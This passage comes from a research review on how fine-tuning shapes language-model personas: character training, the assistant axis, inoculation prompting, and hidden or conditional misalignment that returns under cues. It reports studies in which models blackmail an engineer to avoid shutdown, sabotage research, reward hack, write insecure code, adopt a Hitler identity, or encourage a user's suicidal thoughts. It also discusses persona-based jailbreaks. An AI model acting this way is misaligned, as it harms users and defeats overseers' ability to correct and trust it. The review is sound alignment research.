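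A vector that acts only at certain tokens is narrow in a stronger sense. Removing the vector for City 50337 would not change the model's behavior on any prompt that lacks the code name. The vector's effect can still draw on general knowledge, since the model uses everything it knows about Paris. Similarly, a persona tied to a name or a trigger could affect many kinds of behavior, but only when that name or trigger appeared. But Wang, Engels and colleagues chose to restrict the vector to code-name tokens, so their result shows that a narrow solution exists, not that training an ordinary adapter would produce it. A request for medical advice also has no code name to which training could tie the change.

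Learning 1,000 new facts, as in the experiment on preventative steering, almost certainly requires an update that depends on the input in more complicated ways. Such an update could have a task part that is active on questions like the training data and a persona part that is active on everything. How well the two parts separate would depend on how differently the model represents questions like the training data and other questions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) therefore proposes making these representations less similar during fine-tuning, so that the change affects only the training questions.

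Researchers could find out which description fits a particular adapter by running it twice, once with only its average vector ΔWm and once with only the remainder, ΔW(x − m), and measuring in-domain and out-of-domain rates each time. Wang, Engels and colleagues did something close to the first run but not the second. For insecure code, even the first run is incomplete. Bozoukov and colleagues showed that one vector can make a model say its code is insecure, but they didn't test whether that vector also makes the model write insecure code or give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

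## What deliberate character training shows about the persona part

Chatbot companies sometimes fine-tune a model to change its manner and values on every subject, without aiming to teach it a new skill. Lambert calls this character training in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The persona part should make up nearly all of such a fine-tune, so character training is a good place to see what a persona part looks like.

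### Eleven characters in three small models

AI companies publish little about how they do this. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version. They trained 11 personas, among them sarcastic, poetic, loving, sycophantic and misaligned ones, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona took three steps:

1. **Constitution.** The researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person, such as a promise to find thoughtful ways of bringing humour into serious topics.
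2. **Preference training.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same questions without it. Direct preference optimization then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. **Introspection.** The small model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, in reply to ten prompts such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 transcripts.

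If c is the preferred answer to a question and r the rejected one, the main loss in the second step is

−log σ(β[(log π(c) − log π₀(c)) − (log π(r) − log π₀(r))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the model before training, σ the logistic function and β a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when c gains probability relative to r. Both answers are about the same subject, so they differ mostly in manner, and training on the contrast teaches little about the subject. But the answers also come from different models, so a student learns to write like GLM 4.5 Air as well as like the persona.

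To measure how training changed the models' traits, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two traits out of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge identify which it had chosen. They computed a rating for each trait from 25,000 such choices. Training towards a loving character raised traits like gentleness and lowered opposing ones like arrogance, even though the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. The three models also became more alike, with the average rank correlation between their trait ratings rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. Their shared teacher could explain some of this convergence.

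### Robustness, coherence and ability

A system prompt can also make a model sarcastic, so Maiya and colleagues tested whether character training had changed more than the role a model plays. They added instructions to 500 ordinary questions, telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted the persona from the answer. Models given their persona by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering with a fixed vector preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training gave the highest average score across the models.

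In a second test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model had to continue after the user asked it to say more. The generic first answer often made models trained with only the preference step revert to the generic assistant. For these models, the classifier's F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After the introspection step, the scores rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

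In Zhao and colleagues' terms, a system prompt creates a local persona and character training changes the default one. The result is weaker evidence about why a disposition spreads, because Maiya and colleagues trained on general user requests as well as questions about the traits, and they tested on general requests. A model could pass by learning a manner of answering from examples that cover the range of the test, which is expected under any account of fine-tuning.

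If a persona were just a fixed vector, steering should work about as well as training. But a judge comparing pairs of answers found the character-trained one more coherent than the steered one in 78% of cases for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. Steered sarcasm could turn into capital letters and endless hyphenated insults. However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the training answers. A trained steering vector might also have done better than the ones used, which were extracted from activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that trained vectors can be very different from extracted ones and work as well as adapters.

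Maiya and colleagues also measured general ability before and after training, for three of the personas. These are the scores, in percent, for two of the models and two of the personas:

| Model | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | WinoGrande (common sense) | ARC Challenge (school science) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
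| Llama, misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

They conclude that character training does not reduce ability unless the character calls for it. This fits most of the table and makes the loving Llama a reasonable example of a fine-tune that changes almost nothing but disposition. But it doesn't account for Qwen's loss of about 7 points on TruthfulQA. A third persona, devoted to human flourishing, produced almost the same loss in Qwen, and all three personas raised Qwen's WinoGrande score by 8 to 11 points. Changes that appear with such different characters probably come from something in the shared procedure, as with Terry's two sports models.

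The misaligned persona lowered most of the scores, but it is hard to attribute the drop to a loss of skill. Its constitution includes an instruction to give plausible but misleading information, so many of its training answers were subtly wrong. A benchmark score can't show whether a model has forgotten a fact or is disposed to get it wrong. Qwen's nearly unchanged MMLU score suggests that this training can leave at least the knowledge intact.

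### What a trait direction can measure

Judging answers is one way to detect a trait. The other is to look for it in the activations, with what Chen and colleagues called persona vectors in 2025. As Lambert describes the method, a language model first writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out a trait such as flattery and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both. The persona vector at a given layer is the average activation over the answers that show the trait, minus the average over those that don't:

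v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻)

Feng and colleagues extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. Vectors for opposite ends of a dimension pointed in nearly opposite directions (the cosine between outgoing and solitary was −0.843), and vectors for different dimensions were close to perpendicular. Steering with a sum of the vectors can therefore set several traits at once.

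For a fine-tune, let d be the average activation over the fine-tuned model's answers minus the average over the original model's answers to the same questions. The score v·d/‖v‖ measures how far fine-tuning moved the model along the trait direction v. If the score is as high on unrelated questions as on questions like the training data, that suggests a persona-level change.

The score has several weaknesses, and the most awkward comes from how v is computed. Suppose a two-dimensional space has malice on the first axis and answer length on the second. If malicious answers average (4, 3) and benign ones (1, 1), then v is (3, 2), which includes length because the malicious answers were also longer. A fine-tune that only makes the model more malicious, with d = (2, 0), scores 6/3.6, or about 1.7. One that only makes answers longer, with d = (0, 2), still scores about 1.1. Nadaf avoided this by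 running the same answer through the model under two descriptions of its author, but the usual method compares different answers.

A score near zero is also weak evidence that the disposition is unchanged, because it covers only traits that someone thought to name. Without an ablation, a high score doesn't show that movement along v causes the behaviour.

Researchers have also looked for personas in the original weights. A method that Lambert calls persona subnetworks scores each connection by |w| × A, where w is its weight and A is the average activity of the neuron feeding into it on text typical of the persona. Deleting the lowest-scoring connections, up to 60% of those in a layer, makes the model behave more like the persona without any training. The persona's subnetwork still contains at least 40% of the connections, so it is far from being a small part that one could extract.

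### The default character

Measuring how far a model's persona has moved requires a starting point. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the default assistant among other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 answers per role, and averaged the activations for each role that it played convincingly. They then ran principal component analysis on these averages.

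The first component was almost the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was at the reviewers' end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components it was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the roles.

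Steering models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt other identities. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but under steering it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with ten years' experience. Stronger steering tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis also exists in base models, which Marks and colleagues cite in support of their view. Lu and colleagues tested what it represents there by steering two base models along it while the models completed sentences like "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling, so the association with being an AI must have come later.

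Models also move along the axis without any change to their weights. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide.

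The regressions in the paper suggest that the change is less gradual than the slow, cumulative drift Lambert describes. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous answer. The model seems to respond mostly to what the user has just written, and the user's messages get more extreme as the conversation goes on. To compare a fine-tuned model with the original, researchers therefore need to give both the same conversations. Otherwise a difference in subject could look like a difference in character.

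Distance from the assistant is a poor measure of how harmful a character is. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked it a harmful question. Its position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15 to 27% of the variance. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis could likewise flag a model trained to be loving or poetic as having drifted, just because it has a new default.

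What the axis does offer is a way to hold a disposition in place. Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection of the activations h onto the axis v (scaled to length 1):

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, a projection of 7 stays at 7 and a projection of 2 is raised to 5. Applying this minimum to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% and left scores for mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence about the same. These results come from the best of many settings tried, but they suggest that the default character can be stabilized without much loss of skill.

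### How much of a trained model the character explains

If post-training only refined one character, the model's predictions about everyone else should not change, and often they don't. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer notebook file, much as a base model might.

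There are exceptions. In one experiment, researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin landed heads, or the task of helping to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. This preference appeared across 50 versions of the message, but not in the base model. Training had evidently given the assistant's preferences some influence over text in another person's voice.

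Marks and colleagues do not think this settles how complete their model is. They do think one version of it, in which fine-tuning amounts to updating probabilities over characters based on the training data, is too strong. They also leave open how much skill post-training can add, citing one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers and another in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch.

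### Advice that carried over and practice that didn't

The clearest test of which character data generalizes comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional scenarios where they worked as autonomous agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with different kinds of training data. They measured the results on three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The three involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

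| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that discuss ethics (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
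| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, and the model only has to give a thoughtful answer, without taking actions or using tools. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits.

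The last row is the most informative. Another model call rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should act and why. Without that step, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, even though the subject and the kind of conversation were the same. The second and third rows make a similar comparison for the honeypots. The model declines to do anything unethical in both datasets, but it usually explains why only in the second dataset.

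Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, before a generic round of chat training. The stories were not about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues cite a similar result by Tice and colleagues, who changed how often AIs behave well or badly in pre-training text and found a matching change in how the finished assistants behaved.

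Training aimed at one test can have effects beyond that test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and in larger models. But the agents could search for any method that worked, and generalizing to a new test is easier than generalizing to a new kind of misconduct.

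Anthropic's interpretability team gave a more pessimistic assessment in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out priorities rather than reporting one experiment. The assessment has some credibility because Lindsey also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model* and *The Assistant Axis*, and so has no obvious reason to play down the influence of personas.

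*Teaching Claude Why* gives an example of what Lindsey describes. Most of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats, and training on it worked in chats but failed when the model acted as an agent. The subject of a dataset can therefore be a misleading guide to how far its effect spreads, since data about good character in general can have a narrow effect and data limited to bad medical advice can have a broad one.

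### What the explanations make of this

Simple distance from the training data doesn't explain these results. The honeypot data was much closer to the test than the advice was, but it worked less well. The ordinary chats and the advice were both conversations with a user, yet only the advice carried over to agents.

The persona view does better at first. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence of which character wrote it than an answer that just continues the task. In the mixture of characters described earlier, suppose a principled assistant declines to blackmail 99% of the time and an indifferent one 80% of the time. One refusal then raises the odds of the principled assistant over the indifferent one by a factor of only 1.24. If the principled assistant would give a good ethical explanation 90% of the time and the indifferent one 10%, one such explanation raises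 those odds by a factor of 9.

But the small factors multiply, so ten refusals would count for about as much as one explanation. Kutasov and colleagues trained on about 10,000 refusals, and the model still misbehaved 15% of the time. As with GPT-4o and insecure code, fine-tuning changed the model much less than updating by Bayes' rule would have.

Ordinary learning is a simpler explanation. The model wrote the refusals itself, and it already behaved well 78% of the time, so the refusals were probable outputs. Training on probable outputs changes the weights very little. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution makes it less like what the model would have written, so the corrections are larger, and they all share the constitution's way of reasoning. In the single-layer arithmetic, corrections that are large and have something in common add up to a change that spreads. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues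 make a similar assumption about a persona, that it is both improbable under the model and the same in every example.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could rewrite the advice in prose to which the model assigns equally low probability, without adding any reasons. If misalignment stayed near 19%, the reasons would matter because of what they imply about the character. If it fell to a few percent, unfamiliarity would explain much of the effect.

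Neither explanation covers cases in which a model learns a character but does not apply it. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in fiction. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The training had taught them a good character in some detail but had not fully taught them that the character was theirs. A disposition attached to a name can look broad in one set of tests and narrow in another.

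## Whether an unwanted disposition is removed or only hidden

Claude's good character depended partly on the name in the scenario. A fine-tuned model's bad character can also depend on context, and tests that lack that context will not detect it. Researchers usually judge methods for teaching the task without the disposition by how often the model gives misaligned answers to a few general questions. A low rate could mean that the model never acquired the disposition, or that it acquired one that appears only in contexts nobody tested.

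### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add the same system prompt, which requests the unwanted trait, to every training example but not to the test questions.

The simplest demonstration used correct mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches both habits. When the system prompt during training said to always respond in Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B later gave 75% of its answers in capitalized English. When the training prompt said to always use capitals, the model later gave 96% of its answers in Spanish with normal capitalization. No training example had either combination. The separation was not fully reliable, since the first model gave only 35% of its answers in capitalized English under a slightly different neutral prompt.

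For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets: insecure code, unpopular aesthetic preferences, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three. When tested without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, though the insecure-code models showed it less on coding problems from other sources.

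Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for. With a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the share of coherent code in the model's output rose from 65% to 87%. But the share of that code with vulnerabilities fell from about 28% to 10%, so the model lost most of the insecure coding habit that the dataset teaches, at least when the framing was absent. Each condition had one training run.

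### Why the prompt has to fit the behaviour

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. When a model chooses between two answers and gives probability p to the one in the training data, the gradient pushes up that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the training answer is in Spanish and the model would give it 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If a prompt asking for Spanish raises p to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as large. Training then puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

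This predicts that an irrelevant prompt won't help. Tan and colleagues tested four prompts on insecure code. The general prompt about malice worked, and so did a specific one describing an otherwise helpful and honest model whose code often has subtle errors. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the specific prompt, but no mention of errors, did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

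In another experiment, they created the association themselves by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the system prompt named it Alice and Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. They then fine-tuned the model on German answers. When they used a generic system prompt during this second stage, the model started speaking German as Bob too, but when they used "You are Alice", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt had no such effect on a model that had skipped the first stage, so the effect came from what the model had learned about Alice. The effect was weaker in a version with capital letters.

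Nadaf found supporting evidence in the first training step on insecure code. A framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced how much that step shifted the model towards misaligned answers, and a scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. He did not train these models to the end.

A prompt's wording also matters, however, not just its meaning. Calling the assistant "malicious" nearly eliminated misalignment, while calling it "evil" did much less. When the unwanted trait was a love of owls, a prompt about hating owls protected the model but one about loving birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to matter more here than what the prompt says about owls.

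The explanation also leaves open what the model learns when the prompt is present, since it must learn something for training to lower the loss. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models trained on insecure code became misaligned again under several system prompts, including one about writing secure code. They suggest that a model may learn to express the trait only in certain contexts.

### Broad misalignment in narrow contexts

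Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this possibility in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) for three common remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing in benign data, and training on benign data afterwards. They asked the standard questions both in their usual form and with some feature of the training data added.

In one dataset, the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other recipes were safe. The safe recipes show where the bad behaviour stops, which should help a model learn it narrowly. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on a truthfulness test didn't fall. But when the researchers reworded three of the questions to involve the sea or seafood, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. These questions were about things like money and boredom, and none asked for a recipe.

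The model had learned to be misaligned only in certain contexts, but its behaviour in those contexts was not narrow. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the misalignment there is as varied as ordinary emergent misalignment, including harmful advice and extreme views on subjects far from the training task. Such a change is hard to classify as either task-specific or a change of persona, because it affects only inputs that share something with the training data, but on those inputs it looks like a different persona.

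The other experiments used insecure code or the same code with a security-course framing:

| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a related cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code with a security-course framing | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
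| The same framing | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | up to 31% |

In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer like code. In the next two, it was a teaching context like the one in the training data. For the inoculated models, the cues were system prompts, some of which seemed harmless, such as descriptions of an honest or truth-seeking assistant. These apparently harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version fine-tuned on secure code.

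Mixing in benign data hid a large effect, but later benign training left an effect of only 0.41%. That is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, and most of the eight questions contributed none of these. The later training is better described as having nearly worked against this particular cue.

The security-course dataset was the original evidence that a harmless motive prevents broad misalignment. In GPT-4.1, however, the course framing appears to have only confined the misalignment to teaching contexts. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same cue, so the cue alone doesn't explain the 7.1%. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, so the original interpretation may still hold for it.

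Inoculation can also make a hidden behaviour stronger than the one it suppresses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a version of the dataset of facts matching Hitler's biography in which every fact comes with a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts with that format. With inoculation, it almost never did so under the standard conditions, but did so nearly every time when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Even instructions with the opposite meaning brought the identity back in some training runs. With a second inoculation prompt, the identity returned only under prompts very close to it. The range of contexts that bring a disposition back therefore depends on how the inoculation prompt is worded, and nobody can yet predict that range from the text.

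Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to particular cues. Benign data and inoculation would then remove most of the first change and leave much of the second. This fits the idea that a model has local personas as well as a default one. Adding 5% selected benign data worked very well in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, but it is a form of data mixing, so it may have hidden some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties or preventative steering.

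### Why inoculation still helped in production training

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues offer four reasons why it might have worked better there than in their own experiments.

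The most important difference between the two studies may be what they measured. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the training prompt, so their result applies to misalignment in ordinary use. It doesn't rule out a larger effect under prompts that resemble the training prompt.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers. These are already likely under the inoculation prompt, so the model should have less to learn from them. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them. With the prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. The production study supports the explanation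 that a model's own answers leave it less to learn, because rewriting old episodes to include an inoculation prompt and then using ordinary fine-tuning did not prevent the misalignment.

Anthropic's models also differed in that they wrote out their reasoning during training. Reasoning that mentions that the user wants a wrong answer may work like an inoculation prompt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the restored prompt was 18.4% in the basic experiment and 3.1% when the training data included reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers and the empty reasoning tags, misalignment was 6.3%. About four fifths of the reduction therefore occurred without any reasoning text in the training data, and most of it may come from the format or from differences in the answers.

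The last reason is that cheating on a coding test is less closely associated with malice than writing as Hitler is, so a prompt may more easily break the association. The order of the results fits this explanation, but the results come from different datasets and training setups.

Production training has also produced misalignment that an ordinary safety evaluation would have missed. After models had learned reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave them further safety training on chats. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models acted as agents.

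### Predicting which contexts bring it back

If any of thousands of prompts could revive a disposition, developers need a way to choose which ones to test. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that the model's activations predict which prompts will do so better than the prompts' wording, which is a poor predictor.

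They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, using the inoculation prompt about malice. Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave 1.2% misaligned answers on average. With the inoculation prompt restored, they gave 48.1%. The researchers then tried various other system prompts. For each one, they measured how close the model's activations were to the average activations on the inoculated training examples, using nearly the same cosine measure that Li and colleagues had applied to user prompts. They averaged this similarity over questions that were not used to measure misalignment.

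| Behaviour and model size | Rank correlation with activation similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity compares the new prompt with the inoculation prompt, using a separate language model. It fails completely for capital letters, perhaps because a prompt forbidding capitals has similar wording to one requiring them.

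Closeness to the training data also predicts harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning, so the behaviour may still spread in the usual way after inoculation, but from the context that the inoculation prompt creates rather than from ordinary conversation. Prompts that seem unrelated to the inoculation prompt could revive the behaviour by putting the model in a similar state.

But the correlation does not show that the state causes the return. Some of the prompts directly asked for bad advice, which could both resemble the training context and produce misaligned answers in any model. Subtracting the original model's rate for each prompt would have removed part of this problem. The method also requires access to the model's activations and training data, so an outsider who suspects a hidden disposition couldn't use it.

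### Two attempts at repair

Once developers know a context that revives the behaviour, they can train against it. One method is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of an input. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded inoculated models' answers without the inoculation prompt, and almost all of these answers were aligned. The researchers then restored the prompt and trained the models to give the same answers.

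In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment under the restored prompt fell to near zero. It also fell under paraphrases and indirect references to the persona, which suggests that the repair doesn't depend on the exact wording. But each test used only 8 questions with 5 answers each. If a model's true misalignment rate were 7%, 40 independent answers would still include no misaligned ones about 5% of the time.

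Consistency training copies whatever the model does in the reference context, so it can entrench existing misalignment. It can also have side effects. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after repeated rejection by a user, the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. The model seems to have learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prevent the problem earlier in training. They invented a token to avoid the associations that ordinary words in an inoculation prompt can share with other prompts. During midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about the invented token. The documents explained that AIs may misbehave for research purposes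 when it is present but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the invented token in the system prompt and tested the model without it.

The average misalignment score fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions like the training data and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other tests. The comparison model had the same system prompts but had not seen the documents, so the drop came from what the model learned from them. The model still learned harmless features of the answers, such as writing in German. Documents about other kinds of misbehaviour also partly protected the model from learning to give risky advice.

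The method was disappointing as a remedy, though. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the training topics and about as well elsewhere. The benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought misalignment back even without the special token. The model evidently learned from the rest of the system prompt as well, which had ordinary associations even if the token had none.

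### Testing whether a direction is gone

Trying more prompts can reveal a hidden disposition, but it can't show that a model lacks one. Nadaf therefore proposed a test that needs no prompt. It measures how strongly one has to inject a persona direction into the activations before the model starts to favour misaligned answers. Bringing the disposition back should take a stronger injection than before the edit if the edit removed it, but the same injection should be enough if the edit only suppressed it.

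He applied the test to the untouched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. He projected the persona subspace out of six of the model's weight matrices, two in each of three layers.
2. He injected the main persona direction at those layers, at doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30.
3. At each dose, he measured the margin between misaligned and aligned answers to 75 questions.
4. He defined the onset as the lowest dose at which the average margin was more than 4 nats above its value without injection.

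The onset was 0.15 both with and without the edit. The edited model's margin rose 1.21 times as fast with the dose as the unedited model's. A random direction never reached the onset.

Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model to check whether the disposition had moved to a new direction, since injecting the old one would then prove little. About 97% of the re-extracted direction lay inside the subspace he had removed. He says the direction re-formed, but he did no training after the edit, so the weights had not changed since. The six edited matrices are a small part of the network, and the others can still write along the same direction.

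The result is good evidence that this edit did not remove the persona, but weaker evidence about removal in general, because the injection bypasses the edit. The edited matrices write into the residual stream, while the injected signal enters the stream directly, and later layers respond to it as before. Even an edit that removed every source of the signal would fail the same test unless it also changed how those layers respond. The doses are also too coarse to show a change in onset from 0.08 to 0.15, and no judge read any answers.

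A more basic problem with testing a fine-tune this way is that the original model also responds at 0.15, although it is not misaligned. The test detects the ability to take on the persona, which an ordinary model already has. To find out whether fine-tuning left a hidden disposition, one should compare the fine-tune with the original model. A hidden disposition might show up as a lower onset or a steeper response. If both matched the original, fine-tuning would not have made the persona easier to evoke along that direction.

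### What would justify a claim of absence

Before concluding that a fine-tuned model has no persona-level change, researchers would need to test it in contexts drawn from its training. These include the original system prompt, the format and subject matter of the training examples, and prompts that produce similar activations in the model. The tests should also include paraphrases and prompts with the opposite meaning, since both have revived suppressed behaviour, and agentic tasks if the model will perform them.

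The original model and a model fine-tuned on matched harmless data should serve as controls and receive the same prompts as the model being tested. Under each cue, the tested model's rate of misaligned answers should be close to that of both controls, with enough answers to rule out a difference that matters. If none of 800 answers is misaligned, a true rate above about 0.4% is unlikely, but only if the answers are independent. Repeated answers to the same eight questions are not independent, so the number and variety of questions matter too.

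Matching rates would justify saying that the change is absent from the tested contexts, down to a stated rate. A stronger claim needs evidence from inside the model. The fine-tune should respond to injected persona directions at the same dose and with the same slope as the original. Researchers should test several directions, because training can produce the same behaviour through different ones. They should also test with the training cues present, because a mechanism that only a cue activates would not alter the response without one. Even if all these responses match, the model could behave differently in some untested context. The claim would be stronger still if researchers could explain how the fine-tune performs its task and show that the same mechanism does not make misaligned answers more likely when a cue is present.

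## What follows for choosing and checking training data

Testing a fine-tuned model in every context that might bring back a bad disposition takes a lot of work and is never complete. Choosing data that doesn't teach the disposition would take less work. The evidence supports some advice on how to choose such data, though much of that evidence comes from datasets that researchers made bad on purpose.

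### How collecting data ties a character to a task

The answers in a dataset often share a character as well as a subject. The instructions for producing the insecure-code data, for example, asked for subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, so each example combines a task (writing vulnerable code) with a character (someone who conceals the flaw). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the curator's intent as a confounder, a common cause of both the task and the character, so the two always occur together and nothing in the data separates them. The security-course control keeps the code but changes the apparent intent.

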